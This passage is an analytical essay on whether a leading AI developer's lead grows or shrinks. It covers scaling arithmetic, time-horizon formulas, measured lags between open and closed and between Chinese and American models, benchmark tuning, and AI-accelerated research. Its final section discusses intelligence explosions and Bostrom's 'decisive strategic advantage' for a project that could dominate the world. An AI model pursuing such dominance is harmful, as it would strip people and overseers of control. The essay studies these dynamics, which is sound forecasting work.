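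Games provide a second pair of measures. Bradley-Terry strength, the number behind an Elo rating, has no ceiling unless the game imposes one, but the win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%. Suppose strength equals √C and a human champion has a strength of 10. In year 2, Alder's program beats the champion 55% of the time and Birch's 23%. By year 10, both beat the champion almost always, at 99.996% and 96%. This has already happened in chess, where a cheap phone can beat the world champion. But Alder's program beats Birch's in 99.9% of their games in year 10.

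Success on a fixed task and the time horizon are a third pair, and they are linked by the error rate per step. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability 1 − ε, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The model then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to 50% gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

A model that errs on 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, meaning it can finish a task of that length half the time. At an error rate of 0.5% the horizon is 138 steps, and at 0.1% it is 693. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises accuracy per step by less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula behind these figures to argue that gains which look negligible on short tests can still produce exponential growth in the length of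 task a model can finish.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate both measures with METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Their fixed-budget follower starts level with the frontier at GPT-4, in March 2023, then moves along the same trend at 55% of the leader's speed. In this example, the gap in success rates on a one-hour task peaks at about 34 percentage points in the autumn of 2026 and falls below 3 points by 2033. In 2033, the leader's horizon is about 14,000 hours and the follower's is about 67 hours. Fogelson and colleagues stress that these are stylised estimates, not forecasts.

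Which measure matters depends on the user. Their paper describes two hypothetical software engineers. One has to check an AI system's code every few hours and only needs it to be right each time. Followers' models will eventually be reliable enough for her, so she will have little reason to pay for the leader's. The other wants to hand over the longest projects he can, and the leader's model will always be able to take on longer ones. Some dangerous uses resemble the first case. If a model can cause harm just by helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, followers' models will eventually be able to do so too, and controls on chips can only delay this.

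### How well the horizon formula holds up

Under the formula, the horizon is proportional to 1/ε, which makes it a power of compute. Some evidence supports this. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four powers of ten, levelling off somewhat at the top. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't consider the result decisive.

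The derivation explains why the growth could be exponential but not why it has been so fast. If effective compute at the frontier grows 14-fold a year and errors per step fall with the same exponent as loss, 0.155, the horizon should grow by a factor of only 1.5 a year. In METR's original trend, it grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, and METR's later trends are faster. Either errors on practical tasks fall much faster with compute than loss does, or horizons have grown for other reasons too, such as training aimed at long tasks.

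Its assumption of a constant error rate is also disputed. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's early data roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds.

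Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. Zhao therefore looked at how often repeated runs of the same task agreed. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the runs suggested that the rate rises during a task. Five models in the newer data allowed the strictest comparison, and the result held for three of them, but it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

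Experiments that observe single steps are consistent with Zhao's result. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The planted mistakes did not lower the accuracy of models that reasoned before answering. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of AI agents that make decisions in production systems, also reports an accelerating failure rate.

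This dispute affects how large an advantage in task length a given advantage in reliability produces, but not whether the horizon keeps growing as reliability improves. Suppose the chance of getting through n steps is e^(−εn^k), where k is above 1 if the failure rate rises during a task and below 1 if it falls. The 50% horizon is then (0.69/ε)^(1/k). Halving ε doubles the horizon when k is 1, multiplies it by 1.4 when k is 2, and by 3.2 when k is 0.6. In every case the horizon is a power of 1/ε, so it keeps growing as ε falls.

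### Progress that not everyone shares

Convergence requires the follower to benefit from other developers' progress. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much progress developers share, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's MMLU-Pro score to its training compute, release period and developer. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, or by a little over three per year. This is roughly consistent with the 2.8 in the original argument.

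They also found that private advantages let some developers get as much out of their compute as others would have got from 61 times the amount. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. A fixed advantage of this kind delays convergence but doesn't prevent it. At Birch's threefold growth per year, making up a factor of 61 takes a little under four years.

Algorithmic progress may help rich developers more than small ones, even when everyone shares it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by a modest factor that didn't depend on scale. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at a modest level of performance and 29 times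 as efficient at a higher one, and the researchers extrapolate to a factor of 77 at the compute levels of 2017. They estimate that all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 raised a small developer's efficiency by less than a factor of 100, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000.

A factor of 100 over eleven years is about 1.5 a year, not 2.8. At that rate, the loss formula still has the gap closing, but in its final phase the gap halves every six years instead of every three and a bit. Fogelson and colleagues are right that neither secrecy nor progress that favours scale changes the classification of metrics, as long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing. But the theory guarantees the result only in the limit, and a follower who improves at half the expected pace may wait decades for it.

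### When spending stops growing

The calculation assumes that the leader's spending grows exponentially, and revenue will have to keep up. Suppose Alder's budget stops growing after five years, when it has 1,024 times Birch's effective compute, and both companies' effective compute triples each year from then on. The gap in log₂ C then stays at 10, and the ratio gap in √C stays at 32. This is the fixed-lag case from before: the difference in √C keeps growing exponentially while Alder stays a constant number of years ahead.

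Whitfill and colleagues estimate that slower spending would delay a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029, the date if the current trend continued, to 2033. They use OpenAI's projections of its own spending and a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and not on the supply of researchers, human or artificial.

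If compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, the classification of metrics doesn't change. Fogelson and colleagues prove this by replacing time with its logarithm, since t^b equals (e^b)^(log t). Convergence takes much longer, because it now depends on the logarithm of time.

Real rivals also increase their budgets, unlike the follower in the theory. If Birch spent enough to grow its effective compute eightfold a year while Alder's grew twelvefold, the ratio gap in √C would double about every three and a half years instead of every year. The fixed-budget case describes a university or a small company better than it describes the second-largest laboratory.

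### The years before convergence

A gap on a bounded metric can still grow over the next few years, whatever happens to it in the limit. It grows for longer on harder tasks. With the settings Fogelson and colleagues use, the gap in success rates on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 percentage points around the start of 2028, which is larger and later than the peak for one-hour tasks.

Different systems' scores on each benchmark converge, but researchers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones. The newest benchmark may therefore always be close to its widest gap. Someone who follows only current benchmarks could see a lead that seems permanent, even though the lead on each benchmark is temporary.

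The ceiling may also move. Gundlach and colleagues derive convergence for models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are uncertain whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, because such models can acquire skills the text doesn't contain. They add that a tiny difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in ability. For example, very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but predicting them correctly requires knowing how to do arithmetic.

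### When only first place counts

Some rewards are positional, meaning they depend on rank and not on the size of the lead. For example, a government contract may go to whichever model scores highest. If Alder scores 99.99% and Birch 99.98%, their scores have nearly converged, but Alder still gets the contract. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't handle this case, because the reward depends on both developers' scores at once and jumps when one overtakes the other.

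In practice, luck usually affects who wins, so the size of the lead matters again. If the two models' scores vary by half a point between trials, Birch will win nearly half of the contracts when it trails by only a hundredth of a point. But in a contest like the game above, where strength grows as √C, Alder's odds of beating Birch rise from 2 to 1 after one year to about 1,000 to 1 after ten. A rival in cyberattacks or financial trading could therefore approach the leader's score on every fixed test and still lose more often each year.

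## What the measured gaps show

The argument's second premise is that the leader's lead grows exponentially. Whether it does depends on how fast rivals improve and which scale is used to measure capability, so theory cannot settle the question. Several groups have measured the gap since 2023, most often between open-weight and closed models. Their estimates for 2026 range from about one to ten months, partly because the groups use different criteria for when a follower has caught up.

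### Open-weight and closed models

Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months.

To decide whether one model is clearly better than another, Epoch AI repeatedly takes random samples of its benchmark results and recalculates every score. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag is six months.

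The two rules can give very different lags for the same model. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind under the stricter rule. The frontier then rose to 154.2 in December and 155.9 on 5 February. If Kimi K2.6 scored higher than December's leader in 5% of the recalculations, but did so less often against February's, it would be only two and a half months behind under the looser rule.

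The looser rule also makes the measured lag shorter when the data are worse. The score of a model with few benchmark results varies more between recalculations, so the model beats stronger ones by luck more often.

The average score gap over the same five months was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The gap on any single day depends heavily on who released a model last. In Epoch AI's table it was 6 points on 27 January, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and 9.5 points in March, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro.

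The lag formula divides the score gap by the frontier's yearly gain, which Epoch AI estimates at 14 points. An 8-point gap therefore gives a lag of just under seven months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points gives six to nine and a half months. The result is closer to six months than to four because the formula and the stricter rule both use the scores as measured, while the four-month figure resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor. The remaining difference of about a month is within the error of the yearly gain. If the frontier gained 16 points a year, the formula would give exactly six months.

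For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a score gap of about 7 points. The score gap is safer to compare than the lag, and its change from 7 points to 8 is within the margin of error. The lag appears to have grown by a third, but the three-month figure is too short to match the score gap. Gaining 7 points takes six months at 14 points a year, and would take longer at the slower pace of 2023. The mismatch is probably due to the uncertainty in early models' scores. In one of Epoch AI's tables, Meta's open-weight Llama 3-70B scores 119 with a range of 88 to 125, which overlaps the range for GPT-4 even though GPT-4 scores 6 points higher.

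### The United States and China

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that through the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the March 2023 version of GPT-4. As of late December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

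Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch AI expects the gap between Chinese and American models to resemble the one between open and closed models. Yet the Chinese lag averages seven months and the open-weight lag three, over almost the same years. Some of the difference comes from the rules, because the comparison of countries treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point. Some also comes from American open-weight models such as Llama, which shorten the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. Someone who compares a three-month figure from one analysis with a seven-month figure from another could mistake a difference in rules for a trend.

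In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, with earlier American and Chinese models. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers, and combined the results of several benchmarks using item response theory, the method behind the ECI. GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of a little over four months.

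Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an independent analysis, used the Intelligence Index, a score out of 100 that the research firm Artificial Analysis calculates from a range of benchmarks. On that index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. The measured lag for the same model in the same month was therefore 3.4 months or six, depending on the tests.

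The two indices also disagree about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for it, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the available benchmarks, with a 90% range of about 154 to 158. That is a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months when K3 is compared with neighbouring models, or about six months when fitted trend lines are compared. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

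scaling01 prefers the ECI, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight in the other index and someone chose those weights by hand. Kimi K3 is strong at exactly those tasks. On FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

### Gaps in task length

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by time horizon and puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The figure comes from a curve that Mozilla itself fitted to METR's data. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

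Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, open models' lag of 4.4 months implies a ratio gap of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, which matches Mozilla's figure. When closed models can do 12-hour tasks, open models can do tasks of about seven hours.

Mozilla also finds that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, the ratio gap would close in about 11 months, and open models would take the lead in the summer of 2027. But this projection depends on the slow rate for closed models. METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 4.3 months, and even the slow end of its interval is a little faster than Mozilla's 5.5. If the frontier doubles every four months, open models that double every 3.9 months are barely gaining on it. The lag itself is better supported.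 On 1 September the score gap on the ECI was five points, which is equivalent to a lag of 4.3 months under the lag formula.

### The last months of 2026

Reports about Chinese models became more pessimistic in November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months if Chinese laboratories lose access to chips and to the outputs of stronger models. The article does not explain the method behind the estimate.

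The article also cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The source appears to be Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed frontier models on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index, but the result doesn't measure general capability.

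*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days, as of 3 December, since closed models first reached the scores of open-weight ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an open-weight model from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind. Country of origin therefore doesn't decide which open-weight models are closest to the frontier.

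A lag of 93 days can be consistent with the large score gap in Tom's Hardware's November article, where Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has 65. When a leader jumps ahead, the score gap widens on the same day, but the backward-looking lag can grow by only one day per day. A large score gap with a short lag suggests that the frontier has moved a long way in a short time, though Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests. Because of the same limit, the lag on Raschka's count would not reach the nine-month estimate until June 2027, even if open-weight models stopped improving altogether on 3 December.

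The company Doubleword had been more hopeful about that date. The full title of its *Prediction* says that a frontier open-source model would arrive on 3 December 2026. Its data are more useful than its forecast. Doubleword calculated the lag of open models month by month on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, and the trend line through the monthly averages is almost flat at just under five months. But the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures grew moderately.

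Interconnects, a newsletter by a researcher who helps build open models, objects to averaging because an average can hide a single test on which one model does dramatically worse. The researcher expects open models to stay close in coding, where public code is plentiful and a program can check the answers. The researcher also suspects that the Artificial Analysis index makes open models look closer overall than they are.

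### How often the lead changes hands

A company's lead can keep growing only while that company stays in front, and no American laboratory stayed in front of the others for long in 2025 and the first half of 2026. OpenAI's o1 had the top ECI score at the end of 2024. The table lists each later release that put a different company in the lead. Scores come from Epoch AI for the first two rows, Epoch AI's 2026 table for the next four, and scaling01 for the last.

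| Date | New leader | Company | ECI score | Points above the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | about 3 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 1.1 |
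| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 160 | about 0.7 |

The lead changed hands seven times in a year and a half. The longest lead was OpenAI's, from April to November 2025, and the two shortest lasted about two weeks. Most of the margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so some of these changes may not be real, but where it is unclear which of two companies was ahead, neither was far ahead. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro about two points above GPT-5.2, and on those scores Google would have kept the lead in December.

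Anthropic is the best candidate to break away from the other companies. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI gains 14.3 ECI points a year, compared with an estimated 18 to 25 for Anthropic. If both trends lasted, Anthropic would pull ahead of OpenAI by about 4 to 11 points a year. The range is wide because of one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Tests that developers can train for

Chinese models trailed American ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private tests, according to an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, cited in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The analysis was published before GLM-5.2 came out. The article adds that an American government study from May found a similar gap. Developers can tune a model more easily for public tests, because anyone can read the questions, and Tveit Ihle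 thinks Chinese laboratories may be doing this unintentionally.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points to a financial motive, since high scores on public indices directly affect Z.ai's share price and Z.ai needs them to keep raising money. It also says that the practice is common across the industry, and that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind.

CAISI's software results allow a direct comparison between a public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and PortBench, which CAISI built and does not publish. PortBench has a model rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, then runs hidden tests on the result.

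| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 on PortBench, which is private. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified and five times on PortBench, which supports the suspicion about public tests. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both. Either Anthropic also tunes for the public test, or the models have different strengths and GPT-5.5 is especially good at rewriting tools. One private benchmark isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

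Epoch AI gives this bias as one of two reasons its four-month estimate of the gap may be too short. If the bias is constant, it hides part of the gap but does not affect the trend. The trend would be wrong if open-weight developers had become better at tuning for public tests. That is possible, because the rewards for a high public score have grown along with the companies.

### Unreleased models and unrunnable ones

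The second reason is that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April. Counting it, at the ECI score of 161 that scaling01 derives, would have raised the score gap on 20 April, when Kimi K2.6 was released, from about 6 points to more than 9.

The backward-looking lag would have been the same, because Mythos Preview was far above the follower's level, but the forward-looking lag does change. scaling01's trend lines project that Chinese models will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a range of about nine to 14 months. This is roughly twice the backward-looking lag of the same summer. The longer figure is the relevant one for estimating how long only a few groups will have a dangerous new capability, but it is a forecast.

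The true backward-looking lag can also be longer if the leader holds its finished models longer before release than the follower does. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the hardware available to run the open ones. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration in Mozilla's report uses at least 64 specialised chips to serve it. Mozilla describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who have it. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best one that fits on a single server was about 10 points below the top and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below.

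A government or a cloud company can run the largest open models, so the lag of about four months applies to them. For a university department or a lone criminal with one machine, the gap is several times as large in points. People without the hardware can rent access to an open model from a company that has it, but then they depend on a provider, as users of closed models do.

### When the index changes

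In the reports on the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one was 6 points in April, 3 on 1 September and 18 in November. Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests in between, so these figures should not be plotted as a single line, which would show the gap halving and then growing sixfold in under three months. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 in April. By June, GLM-5.2, which the firm ranked as the best open model, scored only 51 because the index had become harder.

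Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the June version of the index. The Hindustan Times article's claim that Claude Fable 5 is about 17% cleverer is based only on the ratio of these scores.

One remedy is to score every model on one version of the index, as yaroslavvb does, but models from 2023 all get very low scores on today's hard tests, so their order is mostly noise. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) rejects this remedy, arguing that every benchmark is a product of its era and that no single set of benchmarks can measure all the models in the history of the field. The ECI links old and new tests, but one point may not represent the same difference in capability in 2023 as in 2026.

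### The results in order of date

| Period or date | Comparison | Source | Measure | Lag in months | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | Open and closed | Epoch AI | ECI | 3 | 7 |
| 2023 to 2025 | China and US | Epoch AI | ECI | 7 (range 4 to 14) | |
| Jan to May 2026 | Open and closed | Epoch AI | ECI | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule | 8 (7 to 11) |
| April 2026 | Open and closed | Artificial Analysis | Its own index | | 6 |
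| Before June 2026 | China and US | Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Public tests | 4 to 6 | |
| Before June 2026 | China and US | Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Private tests | 8 to 10 | |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 | 9 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | CAISI | Combined benchmarks | 6 | |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | CAISI | Cybersecurity | 4 | |
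| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models | scaling01 | ECI, own calculation | 4.4 to 5.3 | |
| September 2026 | Open and closed | Mozilla | Time horizon; ECI for the score gap | 4.4 | 5 |
| By November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 | |
| November 2026 | China and the West | Tom's Hardware | Estimate without a method; Artificial Analysis index for the score gap | up to 9 | 18 |
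| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Raschka | Days since closed models reached its score | 3.1 | |

The lags in the table vary more by method than by date. Three methods give lags of between 3.4 and six months for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 within a few weeks of each other, excluding the very short figure for Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. That spread is as large as any change in the general lag that a single method has recorded in 2026.

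### Which curves fit

If a follower trails an exponentially improving leader by a fixed amount of time, the gap between their ECI scores and the ratio between their horizons both stay constant. The ECI score gaps of 7, 8 and 5 points are consistent with this, as is Doubleword's flat line.

The data rule out a score gap that doubles every year. The midpoints of Epoch AI's two periods for open and closed models are about 1.8 years apart. If the gap had averaged 7 points in the first period and doubled every year, it would have averaged more than 20 in the second, but the upper end of the measured interval is 11. A gap that doubled every three years would have reached about 10 points. The averages don't rule that out, although the 5-point gap on 1 September is evidence against it.

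The measured gaps are also consistent with a leader that pulls away slowly at a steady rate, and equally consistent with slow convergence or no change. If the gap grew from 7 points to 11 in 1.8 years, it would be growing by about two points a year. Since 4 or 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's would double about every two years. The ratio would then be growing exponentially, but much more slowly than the frontier.

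The difference in hours has almost certainly grown exponentially. At Mozilla's ratio of 1.74, a follower trails by 26 minutes when the leader's horizon is one hour and by about five hours when it is 12. The second premise is therefore true if the lead is measured in hours of work, but even a constant lag would make it true. Measured in points or months, the gap has moved up and down with each release over three years of measurements.

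These conclusions rest mainly on public tests and released models. If tuning for public benchmarks hid two more points of the gap each year, the measurements would show the same flat line even if the leader were steadily pulling away. The private tests show that the hidden part of the gap can be several months long, but their results are scattered so far. Repeated private testing could reveal whether the hidden part is growing. CAISI is well placed to do this because it has a benchmark that developers haven't seen and has been able to test Mythos Preview.

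## Whether AI that speeds up AI research would widen the lead

People did most of the research behind the gaps measured since 2023. If AI takes over a large part of that work, the company with the best AI will also have an advantage in research, and three years of fairly steady gaps may be a poor guide to later ones.

### From an intelligence explosion to a decisive lead

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person (quoted in Marcus, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

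While Good compared machines with people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared rival projects in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let a project dominate the world. He argued that whether one project gets such a lead depends on how long the intelligence explosion lasts compared with the time between projects. If it takes weeks, the leader would finish before a rival four months behind had started, but if it takes decades, several projects could go through it at the same time.

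Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also think fast progress could open large gaps in power between companies with only slightly different technical skill. But they reject Good's inference that automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion. Each discovery can make the next one harder, so progress may slow even after AI does all the research.

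That difficulty is also a reason to expect followers to catch up. The leader has to find new ideas, while a follower can work on problems it knows can be solved, hire people who have seen the solution, or learn from the leader's products. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a recent case in which Claude Mythos seemed to secure Anthropic's lead, but people soon came to regard OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as level with Claude Opus 4.7. This is weaker evidence of catching up than it seems, because Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's public model and Mythos was stronger.

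### A model of feedback and catch-up

A simple model shows how the two forces combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let a be the logarithm of Alder's capability and b the logarithm of Birch's, with Alder ahead:

a′ = r + ka

b′ = r + kb + δ(a − b)

Here r is the progress that both companies would make anyway. The feedback k is how much faster a company improves for each unit of capability it already has, and the catch-up rate δ is how much Birch gains each year for each unit of the gap. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

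(a − b)′ = (k − δ)(a − b)

so the gap is its starting value multiplied by e^((k − δ)t). It grows exponentially if k is larger than δ, and shrinks towards zero if k is smaller. The baseline r cancels out, so an interval scale is enough.

Suppose the ECI is such a scale, and Alder starts out gaining 14 points a year with a lead of 7 points. The left half of the table uses k = 1 and δ = 0.5 a year, and the right half swaps the two values.

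| Years | Alder's points per year (k = 1, δ = 0.5) | Gap in points | Lag in months | Alder's points per year (k = 0.5, δ = 1) | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 7 | 8.3 | 14 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 1.4 | 56 | 14 | 3.5 | 28 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.8 | 224 | 28 | 1.6 | 56 | 1.75 | 0.4 |

The gap doubles every 1.4 years in one case and halves every 1.4 years in the other (0.693/0.5 ≈ 1.4), but the time lag shrinks in both. On the left, Alder's pace quadruples while its lead only doubles, so Birch needs less and less time to reach Alder's earlier level. Without catch-up, the lag would stay the same. In this model, feedback that works equally well for both companies can multiply the gap in points without ever lengthening the lag.

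A short lag wouldn't be reassuring on the left-hand side, because a rival that can do something decisive in six weeks doesn't need a longer lead. At 5 points per doubling, Alder's time horizon is 2.6 times as long as Birch's at the start and 49 times as long after 2.8 years, when Birch is less than two months behind.

Alder's capability grows faster than exponentially here, since its logarithm grows exponentially, but it stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that economists' models have neglected this kind of growth, and that reaching infinity in finite time is harder than those models suggest. It would require the time for one trip around the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero, which can't happen as long as training a new model takes weeks.

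### How much AI speeds up research already

Anthropic grades its own research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Work that Claude led is graded AL4, which means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI and people collaborate, or above, and none was at AL5.

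Anthropic derived these self-reported figures from Slack messages and other internal records. They also measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did those tasks instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment, which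 allows for more error, is that the speed-up is between 1.3 and 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi finds the report alarming but accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

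Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these polls little weight because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

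We can roughly estimate k by treating the whole acceleration as feedback. In the model, a company's yearly gain is multiplied by e^k each year. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about 1.3 years apart, so a factor of 1.9 gives a k of about 0.5, and the interval gives 0.3 to 0.8. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, k would be about 0.4. But one change of pace is very weak evidence for a law of growth, because the pace may have risen once and then stayed at the new level.

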